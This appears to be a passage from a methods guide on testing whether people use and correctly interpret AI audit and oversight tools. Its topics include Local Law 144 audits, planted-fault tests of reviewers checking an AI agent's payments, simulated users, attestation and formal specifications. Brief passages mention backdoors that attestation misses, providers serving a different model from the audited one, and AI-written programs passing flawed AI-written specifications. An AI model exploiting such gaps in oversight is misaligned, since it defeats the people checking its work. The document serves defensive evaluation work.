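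The findings describe a first encounter with the 2022 versions of the toolkits, so they are a poor guide to how current versions perform or what people do after six months. The sample also shrank at every step, from 41 people who answered the recruitment message to 23 who replied to a follow-up, 14 who booked an interview, 12 who attended and 11 who finished. Those 11 were probably more interested in fairness, or less busy, than the other 30. Most people also dropped out of an accompanying online survey, which 71 started and 21 completed.

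Studies of longer use, by contrast, tend to miss people who never adopted the tool. Worth, Panagiotidou and Simperl interviewed 22 users of the Data Ethics Canvas, a free framework for thinking through the ethics of a data project, about its role in their organisations. Such interviews can reveal that what counts as "using" the Canvas varies from place to place, but they can't explain why other organisations never adopted it.

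### Audits that job applicants are supposed to read

Job applicants can also be the intended users of a published audit. New York City's Local Law 144 has applied since July 2023 to automated tools that help employers decide whom to hire or promote. An employer may use such a tool only if the tool has had a bias audit within the past year and the employer has published information about the audit and notified candidates (*From Transparency to Accountability and Back*, 2024). The employer must post a summary on its website, and fines start at $500 for a first violation (*Designing for Ethical AI*, 2026).

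Nobody has a good figure for how many employers comply. *Auditing the Use of Language Models to Guide Hiring Decisions* (2024) cites a count of only nineteen published audits in the law's first six months. Calculating a compliance rate from that count would require a list of the employers the law covers, and employers decide for themselves whether it covers them. An employer with no audit on its website may be breaking the law, may have concluded that its software is exempt, or may have no such software. *Compliant But Unsatisfactory* (Jin, Asemota and colleagues, 2026) calls this "null compliance", a term from an earlier study of the law by Wright and colleagues for cases where the public lacks the information to tell whether an employer has complied.

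The city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection, which enforces the law, has had trouble too. DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) reports that the New York State Comptroller audited the department's work from July 2023 to June 2025 and judged enforcement "ineffective". RiskTemplate's *NYC Local Law 144 Explained* (2026), a compliance guide rather than the audit itself, says that the Comptroller's team reviewed 32 companies and found 17 instances of potential non-compliance, while the department had found one. The figures don't show that half the companies broke the law, because one company could account for several instances and the instances were only potential violations. The gap does suggest that the department's own figures are not a reliable measure of compliance.

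Applicants know less than the department does. The Comptroller's newsletter, reposted by 100 Percent Bronx (2025), says that they are often unaware when AI tools screen them. Applicants who don't know about a tool are unlikely to look for its audit.

An applicant who does find the summary will see impact ratios. An impact ratio is the rate at which a tool selects people from one group divided by the rate for the group it selects most often. If a tool passes 30% of men and 24% of women, the ratio for women is

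$$\frac{0.24}{0.30} = 0.80$$

A woman who reads this learns that the tool passes women at four-fifths of the rate for men, but not whether it picks good candidates or treated her own application fairly. The ratio may not describe this employer's applicants, because the city's rules sometimes allow an audit to use other employers' data. In *A Framework for Assurance Audits of Algorithmic Systems* (2024), Lam and colleagues, who have published audits under the law, consider the calculation insufficient unless auditors first examine how the company governs the tool and assesses its risks.

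A small study could show how well the summaries serve applicants. A researcher would ask, say, 30 recent applicants to find the audit for a job they had applied for, then ask what they learned from it and what they would do about it. The researcher would have to calculate any percentages from everyone asked, including those who never found the page.

### An audit that meets its standard

An audit report may not help much, even if readers find it, if it omits what they need. Jin and colleagues studied this problem in audits of probabilistic genotyping software, which US forensic laboratories use to analyse DNA, including mixtures from several people. The software produces a likelihood ratio, which compares how well the DNA evidence fits two explanations, typically that a suspect contributed to the sample and that the suspect did not. Before using the software in criminal cases, a laboratory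 has to test it in a validation study, which Jin and colleagues treat as an audit and which should establish the kinds of sample the software handles acceptably. Courts have excluded results in at least two federal cases because the sample fell outside the laboratory's limits, so a judge needs to know those limits.

The ASB 018 standard sets requirements for these studies. Jin and colleagues compared it with five audit reports from four laboratories and concluded that all five could pass as compliant. None of the laboratories used the errors it had found to limit the kinds of DNA sample it would analyse.

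The reports also omit other information that a defence lawyer would need. An analyst has to tell the software how many people contributed to a sample, and a wrong estimate can distort the result. Two laboratories tested the software using the true number, which nobody knows in a real case. New York City's medical examiner used analysts' estimates, and these were too low for 25 of 40 five-person samples. The Maryland State Police reported that the software missed true contributors in up to 16% of tests and described the software's performance as expected, but did not say beforehand what would count as a failure. Reports also described the DNA amounts in their test samples only as "varying", so a lawyer could not tell whether the laboratory had tested anything like the client's sample.

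The standard's wording permits all this. It requires laboratories to "address" accuracy and "consider" wrong estimates of the number of contributors, but a laboratory can do both without measuring how often a wrong estimate leads to a wrong result.

Jin and colleagues deliberately chose the most permissive reading of each requirement to find out what the standard would allow. Only one of the five reports contains a claim of compliance with the standard, and three predate it. Two of the five researchers frequently testify as experts in cases that involve DNA software. The study examined documents and did not test readers, so it can show that information is missing but not how often judges make mistakes as a result. At least one court has treated compliance with the standard as a reason to admit the software's evidence.

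Many reports are also hard to find. The developers of STRmix, the software in all five audits, say that 91 US laboratories use it. Jin and colleagues therefore expected around 100 reports to exist, but the public repository held five.

Someone who commissions an AI audit can test the draft report in a similar way, by giving it to an intended reader along with a specific case. If the reader can't tell whether the auditors tested the system on cases like that one, the report needs more work, even if it meets a standard.

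### Finding out why people don't use the tool

Suppose a researcher draws 30 of the invented company's 150 still-unchecked releases at random and meets the developer responsible for each. It is better to ask how the developer decided that the model was ready, and see whether the toolkit comes up, than to ask "Why didn't you use the toolkit?", which invites excuses. The researcher then works down the table below and stops at the first check that fails.

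| Check | Cause if it fails | Remedy |
|---|---|---|
| The developer knows that the toolkit exists and covers this kind of model | Ignorance | Mention it where the decision happens, such as on the release form |
| The developer can open it and load the data it needs | Lack of access | Grant the permissions and supply the data; outside auditors may need a legal right to data and protection from retaliation |
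| The developer gets an answer that he or she can act on, given a free afternoon | Poor fit | Change the tool or choose another |
| The developer uses it on the next release with nobody watching | Lack of incentive | Allow time for the check, require it before release, and act on what it finds |

Giving developers a free afternoon with the toolkit separates dislike of the tool from lack of time, the two causes that people most easily confuse. Developers often say they have no time for a tool, whether they dislike it or are really too busy. If a developer still makes no progress after the free afternoon, the toolkit is at fault, but redesigning the screen won't help one who succeeds and then skips the check at the next release anyway. Some of the skipped checks may also not have been worth the effort, as Herley argued of security advice.

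Suppose 12 of the 30 developers had never heard of the toolkit, 6 lacked access, 5 found that it didn't suit their model, and 7 could use it but didn't. If the same proportions held across 150 releases, not knowing about the toolkit would account for about 60 of them. The sample is small, so the true share could be from about 23% to 59%. Announcing the toolkit won't produce 60 more checks, because some of those 12 developers will lack access too. The researcher can find out how many by telling them about the toolkit during the interview and then going through the rest of the table with them.

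Local Law 144 fails at both ends of this table. Many applicants don't know there is an audit to look for, so they need a notice that reaches them when they apply. Employers have little reason to publish an audit if they can decide that the law doesn't cover them and the department seldom notices. A better template for the summary wouldn't help either group until someone fixed those problems.

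## Designing a test with planted faults

Once testers know that the intended users open a tool, they need to measure how often those users make the right decision with it. They run two kinds of study for this. A formative test is a small study run during design to find problems while they are still easy to fix. A summative test checks whether the finished tool meets a pass mark.

Both need planted faults. In a formative test of a shop's website, an observer can usually see when someone gets stuck, but a person who overlooks a wrong figure doesn't look stuck. The observer therefore has to know in advance where the wrong figure is.

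Both kinds of test follow the same steps. The team writes down the decision and the harm of getting it wrong, recruits participants, chooses tasks, plants faults among sound items, sets a comparison condition, fixes the measures and runs a pilot. The running example is an invented company whose AI agent prepares payments to suppliers. Accounts clerks see each payment on a review screen, next to the invoice and the agent's summary, and either release it or hold it. The company has designed a new screen and wants to know whether clerks catch more bad payments with it.

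### The decision, the people and the task

A clerk decides whether to release or hold a payment. Releasing a bad payment may lose the whole sum, while holding a good one delays a supplier by a day and takes up twenty minutes of someone's time. The team should write down both harms, or it may count a screen as a success when it only makes clerks hold every payment. Jin and colleagues conclude from their study of DNA software audits that evaluators need a clear statement of a tool's goals, even if outsiders have to write it.

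The best participants are the clerks, who know which suppliers invoice in euros and have seen thousands of ordinary payments. Other people can reasonably stand in for them when the decision doesn't require that knowledge. Comparing two security codes is much the same task for an accountant and a student, so it was reasonable for Cranor to report on online participants who played the role of accountants. People who have seen an earlier version of the tool are poor substitutes for new users because they know where to look. Eight of the twelve participants in the second study by Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues had also taken part in the first, but the researchers recruited all new participants for the third, which measured performance more formally.

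Choosing a realistic task is harder. Cranor sorts security studies by how real the task and the risk are. Researchers can observe real activity. They did this when a university began requiring a second factor, such as a phone, to log in, and found that students got locked out of their dormitory rooms and that people knocked their login tokens out of sync by accidentally pressing the button. A laboratory test would probably have missed both problems. However, the events researchers want to study may be rare in the field, and researchers usually can't control the conditions there.

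Researchers can also give people a hypothetical security task. In Cranor's password studies, participants imagined that someone had broken into their email account, and chose a new password as they normally would. The passwords resembled those on real accounts, but people in such studies may be more alert than usual. The third approach is to give people a real task that has nothing to do with security and simulate the risk, as in the paper-clip shopping study. This is the closest to how people encounter faults at work, though participants are still doing what a researcher asked.

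For the payments test, clerks should clear a normal day's queue at their normal pace. Time pressure matters because participants with nothing else to do can make up for a bad display with extra effort. Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues gave people about five minutes per answer and free use of a web browser, and many redid the agent's task themselves. The researchers suspect this reduced the difference in results between the two displays. Several participants said they wouldn't go to such trouble in everyday life.

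### Planting the faults

The company's record of past mistakes is the best source of faults. The team can copy a sound payment, add one error to the copy, and show the original to half the clerks and the copy to the other half. If clerks hold the faulty payment more often, the error is probably the reason, since an unfamiliar supplier or an odd-looking invoice would appear in both versions.

The faults should range from obvious to subtle:

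| Planted fault | What the clerk has to do to catch it |
|---|---|
| The agent pays $41,800 on an invoice for $4,180 | Compare two figures on the same screen |
| The company paid the same invoice last month | Open the payment history |
| The supplier's bank details come from a forged email | Ask where the new details came from |
| The agent's summary mentions a manager's approval that isn't in the file | Notice that a document is missing |

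If every fault were as easy to spot as the misplaced decimal point, clerks might catch them all with either screen, and the test wouldn't show which screen works better. The same would be true if clerks caught none of them. The overall hit rate also depends on the mix of easy and hard faults, so a team could raise it almost as high as it liked by adding easy ones. The team should report the hit rate for each fault separately and compare screens only on the same set of faults.

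The team should also record whether the screen displays each fault correctly, to separate the tool's errors from the clerks'.

Planting one fault per participant preserves the surprise, as in Anthropic's experiment with a single dangerous command, but it yields only one yes-or-no result from each person. With more faults, the test yields more data, but clerks start hunting for errors. If one real payment in 200 is bad, a clerk would have to review about 800 payments to see four bad ones. A workable compromise is to give each clerk 40 payments with four faults. That is twenty times the real fault rate, so clerks will probably catch a larger share of the faults than they would in real work. The team can check for this by analysing each clerk's first fault separately, since the clerk is unsuspecting only until then. For this to work, the order of the faults has to vary between clerks.

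Someone who does the job but didn't design the test should review the answer key. In their second study, Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues let participants mark an agent's answer as right, wrong, or "insufficient information to confirm". They had planned to score every response as correct or incorrect, but realised during the study that "insufficient" was a fair response to several questions. The first author decided which ones before the analysis, which is much better than deciding afterwards, but a pilot could have revealed the problem earlier. The third study allowed only yes or no, which simplified scoring but removed a response that a careful person might have good reason to give.

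How people give their answers can change how many faults they catch. Cranor reports that people in the code-comparison experiment made more mistakes when they had to pick the matching code from several than when they had to say whether two codes matched. If clerks will press "release" or "hold" at work, the test should have the same two buttons.

### Choosing a comparison

The old screen is the natural comparison for the new one, because a 60% hit rate with the new screen is an improvement only if clerks score lower with the old one. A team that doubts whether any screen helps can add a group that gets only the invoice and the payment order.

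Both groups need to check the same payments. In the second study by Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues, participants recognized 39% of the wrong answers as wrong when they saw a flowchart of the agent's steps, and 65% when they saw a checklist of requirements and assumptions. But each display came with different questions, so the checklist may have scored higher because its questions were easier. The researchers acknowledge this, and in the third study they rotated the questions between the two displays.

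In a within-subjects design, every clerk uses both screens, so differences in skill between clerks largely cancel out and the test needs fewer people. But experience with one screen carries over to the other. If clerks learn to check bank details from the new screen, they will keep checking them when they return to the old one, and the new screen will look less useful than it is. Starting half the clerks on each screen spreads such effects out but does not remove them. A between-subjects design gives each clerk only one screen, which avoids the carry-over but takes many more people. It is the better choice when people learn something from the tool or when the test depends on surprise. A company with 25 clerks may still have to use the within-subjects design or borrow clerks from elsewhere.

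### What to tell participants

Warning clerks about the planted faults tests whether they can find them, while giving no warning tests whether they do so unprompted. The results can differ widely, as they seemed to for the voters with altered ballots. The company should run both versions if it can afford to. If clerks catch 80% of the faults with a warning and 30% without one, the screen displays the faults well enough and the problem is attention. If they catch 30% either way, the company needs to change the screen or the training.

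Researchers need to justify hiding part of a study, because participants can't fully consent to something they don't know about. Cranor says researchers may make participants feel at risk but must not actually put them at risk, and should debrief anyone they deceive. An ethics board should approve the plan first. Often the team can hide less than it expects to. For example, it could truthfully tell clerks that the study compares two review screens and that they will learn some details at the end.

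In the debriefing, the team should tell participants what it hid and why, show them the faults, and let them withdraw their data. The team should also explain that many people miss such faults, because someone who has just released $41,800 to the wrong account in front of an observer may feel awful about it. The debriefing should ideally wait until everyone has finished. If it can't, the team should at least ask early participants not to discuss the test with others. When an employer runs the test, managers should see only group results, because clerks who suspect that the test will count in their next appraisal will reasonably resent it and will check more carefully than they do at work.

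Planting faults in the live queue gives the most realistic result but needs the most care. Somebody has to keep a list of the planted payments, and a block later in the payment process must stop any that a clerk releases.

### Measures, and what a questionnaire misses

Before the first session, the team should write down its main measure, normally the hit rate, along with the false-alarm rate and the time per payment. It should also decide when to exclude a participant and what counts as a hit. For example, a clerk may hold the payment with the forged bank details because the invoice looks untidy. That counts as a hit if the company cares only about the money, but not if it wants to know whether the screen made the forgery visible. Asking clerks "why?" after each decision shows whether they noticed the forgery, but it also slows them down and may make them more careful.

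Many teams would prefer to use the System Usability Scale (SUS), the satisfaction questionnaire from the messenger study. Respondents rate ten statements, five favorable to the system and five unfavorable, from 1 to 5. A favorable statement scores the rating minus one, and an unfavorable one scores five minus the rating. Multiplying the sum of these scores by 2.5 gives a final score from 0 to 100.

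One of the ten SUS statements is about how confident the user felt, but none is about whether the user made the right decision, which the user often couldn't judge. If the new screen raises a clerk's rating of the confidence statement from 3 to 5, the SUS score rises by five points, even if the confidence is misplaced. The new display in the third agent study seemed to produce false confidence.

Asking people directly how well a tool helps them check answers isn't a reliable test either. In their second study, Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues asked participants to rank the designs by how well each would help them validate an answer, and the agent's original display came first. Yet in the next study, people caught no more wrong answers with a version of that display than with its replacement. People's accounts of their own diligence also can't replace observation. Cranor describes research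 that compared what home computer users said about their security habits with the state of their machines, and found that more engagement did not always mean a more secure computer.

The SUS is still worth including in the test as a secondary measure. A low score can indicate that clerks will avoid the screen, and comments made alongside it often suggest why.

### How many people

The right number depends on whether the team wants to find design problems or compare two designs. Suppose a problem affects a share $p$ of users. The chance that at least one of $n$ participants runs into it is

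$$1-(1-p)^n$$

because $(1-p)^n$ is the chance that all of them escape it. With five participants, a problem that affects 31% of users turns up with probability $1-0.69^5$, or 84%. One that affects 5% of users turns up with probability $1-0.95^5$, or only 23%. The team would need 32 participants for an 80% chance of seeing it.

The 31% figure comes from Nielsen's *Why You Only Need to Test with 5 Users* (2000) and is the average share of problems that one user reveals across many projects. If the budget covers fifteen participants, he advises testing them in three rounds of five, with a redesign after each round. Later rounds can show whether a redesign failed or caused new problems, and can reveal deeper problems that superficial ones had kept people from reaching. For two very different groups of users, he suggests testing three or four people from each.

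The advice to test in rounds is sounder than the claim that five users find 85% of the problems, which assumes that every problem is equally easy to find. If half of a screen's problems affect 57% of users and the other half affect 5%, the average problem still affects 31% of users, but five users will find about 98% of the common problems and 23% of the rare ones, or 61% overall. MeasuringU's *Will Five Users Really Find 85% Of All Usability Problems?* limits the claim to problems that affect more than about a third of users, and adds that a team that changes the users or the tasks has to start again.

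How many problems a small test finds also depends heavily on which users happen to take part. *Beyond the five-user assumption* (2003) tested 60 people and drew random sets from them. Some sets of five found 99% of the problems and others only 55%, while every set of ten found at least 80%. *Why and when five test users aren't enough* warns that such small tests can badly mislead a team about how frequent and severe the problems are. This is a serious drawback when testing a checking tool, because a problem that affects one clerk in twenty might let through the largest fraud.

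Five participants are also far too few to estimate a hit rate. If three of five clerks catch a fault, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 15% to 95%.

Comparing two screens takes many more people. Suppose clerks catch 40% of faults with the old screen, and the company wants to be able to detect a rise to 60%. By convention, it accepts a 5% risk of declaring a difference when there is none (the two-sided significance level) and wants an 80% chance of detecting the rise if it is real (the power). If each clerk meets one fault, each group needs

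$$n=\frac{\left(1.96\sqrt{2\bar p(1-\bar p)}+0.84\sqrt{p_1(1-p_1)+p_2(1-p_2)}\right)^2}{(p_2-p_1)^2}$$

Here $p_1$ is 0.4, $p_2$ is 0.6 and $\bar p$ is their average, 0.5. The numbers 1.96 and 0.84 come from the normal distribution and correspond to the 5% significance level and 80% power. The top of the fraction is about 3.87 and the bottom is 0.04, which gives 97 people per group, or 194 in all. Smaller improvements take many more people to detect because the formula divides by the square of the difference. Detecting a rise from 40% to 50% would take 388 people per group.

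Two changes to the design reduce the number of people needed. In a within-subjects test, where each clerk meets one fault on each screen, about 100 people would be enough, and fewer if some clerks are consistently better than others. Alternatively, each clerk can meet several faults on a single screen. Four faults given to one clerk provide less information than one fault given to each of four clerks, because careful clerks tend to catch more of them than others do. If the correlation between one clerk's results on any two faults is 0.2, the number of decisions required grows by a factor of $1+3\times0.2=1.6$. That makes 155 decisions per group, or 39 clerks. The 0.2 is a guess that the company would have to check against its own data. The test would also only show how the screens perform on those four faults, however many clerks take part.

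The third study by Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues had 24 judgements of wrong answers per display. Even if all 24 had been independent, a test of that size would have detected a rise from 40% to 60% only about 28% of the time. The researchers say the study lacked power and report effect sizes with confidence intervals instead of significance tests. Their result is weak evidence that the new display doesn't help.

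The last step is a pilot with two or three people to check that the instructions make sense, the logs record what they should, and clerks can get through 40 payments in the time allowed. If the pilot clerks catch every fault or none, the team should change the faults. Pilot results don't count towards the main test.

### Simulated users

Recruiting 78 clerks is expensive, so a team may want to have a language model simulate them. Models do well at inspecting apps for usability issues. In *Synthetic Heuristic Evaluation* (2025), a model that checked two apps against general design principles identified 73% and 77% of the issues, compared with 57% and 63% for five human experts combined. Someone would still need to check the model's list, since *Can GPT-4o Evaluate Usability Like Human Experts?* (2025) found that 24.3% of the issues GPT-4o reported were false positives.

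To stand in for a user, a model has to make mistakes where people do. *Synthetic Cognitive Walkthrough* (2025) found that a model navigated mobile apps very well but didn't run into trouble where people did. One likely reason is that people forget earlier screens that a model can still refer to. Kuric, Demcak and Krajcovic (2026), in *What Would GPT Click*, compared GPT-4.1 with 3,431 participants in twelve studies of where people first click on a page. The model's most common choice matched people's in 71% of tasks. But people chose nine different places per task on average, and the model chose about five. The clicks it missed included revealing mistakes, such as confusing two similar labels. All three researchers work for a company that sells tests with human participants, so they have an interest in this result, though other groups have reached similar ones.

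Simulated users are also too agreeable. In *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (Zhou, Sun and colleagues, 2026), 451 people and 31 simulators acted as customers of the same AI service agent. When the agent made a mistake, people tended to push back, whereas simulators quietly tried something else. Simulators also rated the agent more favorably. In *Lost in Simulation* (Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues, 2026), changing only the model that played the customer moved an agent's success rate from 67% to 76%. The simulated customers predicted the agent's results with speakers of Standard American English better than with speakers of African American Vernacular English, so a simulated test could hide a problem that affects mainly one group.

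The closest evidence on overreliance comes from *Can LLM User-Proxies Stand In for Humans in Reliance Measurement?* (Wang and Hu, 2026), which used simulated users to repeat an experiment on people. Participants saw the start of an AI system's answer and chose whether to use the full answer or look it up themselves. For confidently worded answers in college mathematics, 90% of people relied on the AI, while one simulated user did so 5% of the time and another 95%. The best simulated user missed the human reliance rates by 22.5 percentage points on average. It also misjudged the differences between subjects, such as mathematics and law, by 8.3 points, whereas assuming no differences would have given an error of 4.6 points. Rerunning the study with new people would have given an error of about 3.5 points, according to a calculation that treats every choice as independent.

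Wang and Hu tested only open models with up to 72 billion parameters. A stronger model might do better, but capability alone doesn't seem to be enough. Kuric and colleagues saw no meaningful improvement with GPT-5.2. Li, Li and colleagues (2026), in *How Well Can LLM Agents Simulate End-User Security and Privacy Attitudes*, scored twelve models on 30 findings from studies of real people. The averages ranged from 50 to 64 out of 100, and newer and larger models were not reliably better. Some setups scored above 95 on individual behavior tests, but scores that high may be a sign of exaggeration. By the paper's formula, a simulation scores 50 on such a test if the experimental change has no effect, and it can reach 95 only if the change makes the behavior about 63 times as common, which seldom happens with real people.

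A more basic problem is that the company can't show that a simulator predicts clerks' hit rates on the new screen without measuring those rates. Past agreement on other screens helps only if the new screen doesn't change how people behave, which is what the company wants to find out.

Before the clerks arrive, a model can still work through all 40 payments overnight and point out contradictory instructions, broken links and unintended faults. If it holds a payment that the answer key lists as sound, someone should recheck that payment before the first session.

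## Testing whether people understand what a proof establishes

Someone who checks a valid proof may still make a bad decision if the proof doesn't cover what they are worried about. With AI systems, the proof may be an attestation of which software a computer is running, or a mathematical proof that a program obeys a written rule. In both cases, testers need to find out whether users understand what the proof does and doesn't guarantee.

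### From the chip to the decision

Suppose a law firm wants an AI service to summarize confidential contracts. The service runs on a cloud company's machines, and the firm doesn't want the cloud company's staff to read the contracts. The AI provider therefore runs its software in a trusted execution environment.

When the environment starts, the hardware measures the software by computing a hash, a short string of characters that changes if anyone alters the software. A secure chip then signs the measurement with a private key that nobody can extract. The signature also covers a public key that the software just generated, so the firm can encrypt its contracts so that only this copy of the software can decrypt them. The firm's own software checks the signature with the chip maker's public key and compares the measurement with a published list of approved versions. If both checks succeed,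 someone at the firm decides whether to send the contracts.

The two checks have definite answers, but the decision also depends on whether the approved software deserves approval. *A Confidential Computing Transparency Framework for a Comprehensive Trust Chain* (2024) points out that attestation can't detect a backdoor in the approved version, because that version's measurement will match the list. Hardware is even harder to check, since nobody has a scalable way to confirm that a particular chip matches its published design.

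### Attaching an audit score to a model

A provider could also have one model audited and then serve another. *Attestable Audits* (Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues, 2025) describes a system that prevents this even if the provider and the auditor don't trust each other. The provider wants to keep its model's weights secret, and the auditor wants to keep its test questions secret so that the provider can't prepare the model for them.

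Each of them checks the attestation of a trusted execution environment and then sends encrypted material to that environment. The software inside runs the tests, produces a single score, and publishes in a public log an attestation that ties the score to the hashes of the model, the test code and the test data. When a customer later uses the service, another trusted execution environment loads the model, computes its hash, and stops if the hash doesn't match the one in the log. Each answer comes with an attestation that links it to the model, the score and the question. If the answer is harmful, the customer can show a regulator that a model with a good score produced it.

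The prototype ran a small model, Llama-3.1-8B, on three standard tests with 500 prompts each. It produced fewer than two tokens (word fragments) per second, compared with 202 on a graphics processor. It cost $5.80 per 100,000 tokens, about 48 times the graphics processor's $0.12. The paper reports 21.7 times, but that figure matches its prices for an ordinary processor without the protected environment. Schnabl and colleagues expect that newer hardware could reduce the overhead to about five times.

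Customers could easily infer too much from a valid attestation of this kind:

| What a customer might conclude | Does the attestation support it? |
|---|---|
| The service is running the model in the audit record | Yes, if the hardware is sound |
| Nobody has changed the score since the audit | Yes, if the hardware is sound |
| The cloud company can't read my contracts | Only if the approved software doesn't pass them on |
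| The audit was a good one | No |
| The model will do well on contracts like mine | No, unless the audit tested similar contracts |
| This summary is correct | No |

An audit of ten easy questions would produce a perfect score and an attestation as valid as one from a harder audit. Because the test data can stay secret, the customer may be unable to tell how easy the questions were and has to rely on the auditor, or on a regulator who has seen them.

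The first row also needs a qualification, because some protected environments are too small for a large model. The system therefore lets a provider audit a compressed version and serve the full one. An attestation then proves that one model came from the other, but not that they behave alike. In the prototype, the compressed model answered 51.4% of general-knowledge questions correctly, while a less compressed copy on a graphics processor answered 58.9%, though the two setups also differed in how much text the model could handle at once. A customer who reads "audited model" may not realize that the score came from a different version of the model they are using.

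### People learn the protections better than the limits

*You do understand that people don't trust technology?* (McCall, Carreira and colleagues, 2026) tested short explanations of trusted execution environments on 966 online participants in two surveys. The researchers gathered 36 existing explanations from technology companies, news sites and other sources, and wrote 12 new ones from the common elements. Participants imagined joining a medical study or buying a smart home device that used the technology to protect their data. They said whether they would join or buy and how safe they thought their data would be, then judged statements true or false.

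In the first survey, people correctly judged 86.5% of the statements about the technology's protections, but only 71.5% of those about its limits. While 87.2% knew that a member of the research or development team could access their data, only 57.2% recognized that such a person could steal and sell it, compared with the 50% expected from guessing.

McCall and colleagues suggest that people may have found the limits harder because the explanations stated most of the protections outright and left readers to infer the limits. The questions are also weak because the correct answer for all five statements about protections was that some person or attacker could not get at the data. A participant who believed that the technology kept everyone out would have scored five out of five without understanding it. The same participant would have failed most of the questions about limits, so a test needs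 both kinds of question.

Plainer wording helped, but mostly with the point it stated. Some explanations used the phrase "confidentiality and integrity", while others stated that only authorized people could view or change the program and data. With the plainer version, participants correctly answered that an employee on an unrelated team would not have access 95.1% of the time, up from 88.7%, although the improvement was statistically significant in only one of the four scenarios. A sentence about malicious software raised the share of correct answers about that threat from 74.0% to 87.8%, a significant improvement in three scenarios, but it nearly gave participants the answer.

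For the second survey, the researchers wrote a page of frequently asked questions. Participants who had to view it did much better on what it covered. For example, 72% of them knew that it is possible to check whether the environment is configured correctly, compared with 36% of those without the page. But they were less likely to recognize that an insider could sell their data. Without the page, 70% recognized this, compared with 60% of those who had to view it and 55% of those who could choose to open it. Only one of these comparisons was significant, in one scenario, so chance may explain part of the drop. The drop is still a good reason to repeat the questions about limits whenever a team adds reassuring detail.

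No explanation significantly changed people's willingness to join the study or buy the device. Across the first survey's scenarios, 20% to 22% said they definitely would and another 50% to 56% said they might. Musale and Lee had earlier found that people who understood the technology were more comfortable sharing data. McCall and colleagues attribute the difference in results largely to method. They also point out that trusted execution environments don't address many of people's worries, so someone can understand the technology and still refuse to buy the device. Participants wanted to know what the company would collect, how long it would keep the data, and what would stop its own staff from leaking it.

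Willingness to use a service is therefore a poor measure of understanding unless the test also varies the facts. The test could show the law firm's staff one service whose measurement matches the approved list and another whose measurement doesn't. It could also show them two services with identical attestations, one of which has a contract that lets the provider keep everything it receives. A good explanation should make people more willing to use the sound service in each pair and less willing to use the other.

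### Comfort, trust and misconceptions

The transparency study measured comfort instead, and its results were more favorable. Its researchers recruited 817 people and analyzed responses from 758. Participants watched a video about trusted execution environments, then rated six imaginary virtual assistant apps that needed different kinds of personal data. The apps also differed in who had reviewed the code: nobody, the developer's own experts, outside experts or the public. The researchers first ran the study with a brief explanation and three true-or-false questions, then repeated it with new participants, about one more minute of explanation and ten multiple-choice questions.

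People were least comfortable with apps that nobody had reviewed. After the brief explanation, they were most comfortable with review by outside experts. After the fuller one, they were most comfortable with review by the public, and three quarters preferred it to review by outside experts.

Misconceptions probably account for part of this change. In the first run, 18% wrongly believed that reviewers could see or tamper with users' data, which would be a sensible reason to oppose letting the whole public review the code. Another 11% believed that only the outside experts were real experts, or that these experts had better access to the system. These figures fell to 6% and zero in the second run.

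The researchers changed the video, the quiz and the description of the outside experts all at once, so the study can't show which change helped. The misconception figures are also rough, because they come from what people volunteered when they explained their ratings. Of 738 written answers, only 286 contained anything the researchers could use, and someone who holds a misconception may never mention it. Asking every participant directly would give a better count.

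People's own estimates of their understanding aren't reliable either. In *Building trust in remote attestation through transparency* (2024), 35 people recruited at a university used a phone app to check two smart speakers for malicious software. The app gives a speaker a calculation that uses all its computing power, so any hidden malicious software would slow the calculation down. This kind of attestation doesn't need a secure chip. The phone and speaker communicate by sound so that the user can tell which speaker is answering. Participants saw one speaker pass and the other fail, then reset the second speaker and saw it pass.

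Sixteen participants opened an explanation in the app, and ten of them could later describe the process in their own words. None of the 19 who didn't open it could. Participants chose whether to read the explanation, so those who did may have been more curious or technically minded. Ten people asked for general information about the process, and nine of them hadn't opened the explanation. Four people claimed in the questionnaire to understand the process but couldn't explain it in the interview.

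The researchers conclude that transparency increases trust in attestation, but the attestation in their study was simulated. Amazon's speakers are closed systems and the researchers considered it unethical to use real malware, so they chose the results themselves. The phone and the speaker communicated through a server, not through the tones that participants heard. Some participants suspected that the speakers weren't really compromised, but even a participant who understood the explanation well could not have used it to tell that the attestation was fake.

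The explanation also reduced some misplaced trust, which a tester should count as a success even if it disappoints people. Some participants had assumed that attestation would stop the manufacturer from collecting their recordings, and were disappointed to learn that it only detects tampering by others.

### Proofs about a program's behavior

Attestation identifies a program, whereas a formal proof can establish that the program follows a rule in every possible run, including untested ones. The rule, called a formal specification, is a precise logical statement of what a system must do. Software can check the proof, but people have to decide whether the rule matches what they intended.

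Suppose the payments company wants to be sure that its agent never releases a large payment without a manager's approval. Someone might write this rule in linear temporal logic, a common language for statements about how events unfold over time:

$$\text{release} \rightarrow \text{approved}$$

The arrow means "if the agent releases the payment, then a manager has approved it". The formula looks right, but without a word for "always" it applies only to the first moment of a run. An agent that waited one second and then released every unapproved payment would satisfy it. The correct version needs the operator $G$, which means "at every moment from now on":

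$$G(\text{release} \rightarrow \text{approved})$$

People do make this mistake. In *Little Tricky Logic*, Greenman, Saarinen and colleagues (2022) spent two years studying how researchers and learners understood the language, using three written surveys and one round in which people thought aloud. Some participants left out "always", as though the formula implied it. Others misread "until". In this logic, "hold the payment until a manager approves it" requires the approval to come eventually, while in everyday English it might never come. People made the most errors when translating English into logic.

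If an AI system writes the specification, people don't have to do that translation, but they still have to judge the result. Siu, Leahy and Mann (2023), in *Surprisingly Tricky Logic*, asked 62 people whether sets of temporal-logic rules would keep a simulated robot safe and let it complete its task in a game of capture the flag. On average, people judged 45% of the specifications correctly. They tended to accept specifications as valid, so they did better on the valid ones. They were also about as confident when they were wrong as when they were right, and those who already knew formal methods were especially prone to overconfidence. In a follow-up, *Still Tricky Logic* (Hurley, Paleja and colleagues, 2024), average accuracy was 65%, and practice exercises made no significant difference, with or without feedback.

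The tendency to accept is most dangerous when an AI system has written both the program and the specification. If the specification lacks "always", a bad program may satisfy it and the proof checker will correctly confirm that it does, leaving the person who reads the specification as the only safeguard.

A company that relies on such readers can test them with planted faults, such as a missing "always", an "or" in place of an "and", or a rule that holds only because its condition never arises. Half the specifications should be sound. The company could also compare how well readers do with the formula and with a display of concrete runs. Software could find a run that the faulty rule allows, such as a payment that the agent releases on Monday and a manager approves on Tuesday, and show it to a manager, who can judge whether it should be possible without knowing any logic. The display would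 need its own planted faults, though, because readers who see three sensible runs may assume that all the others are sensible too.

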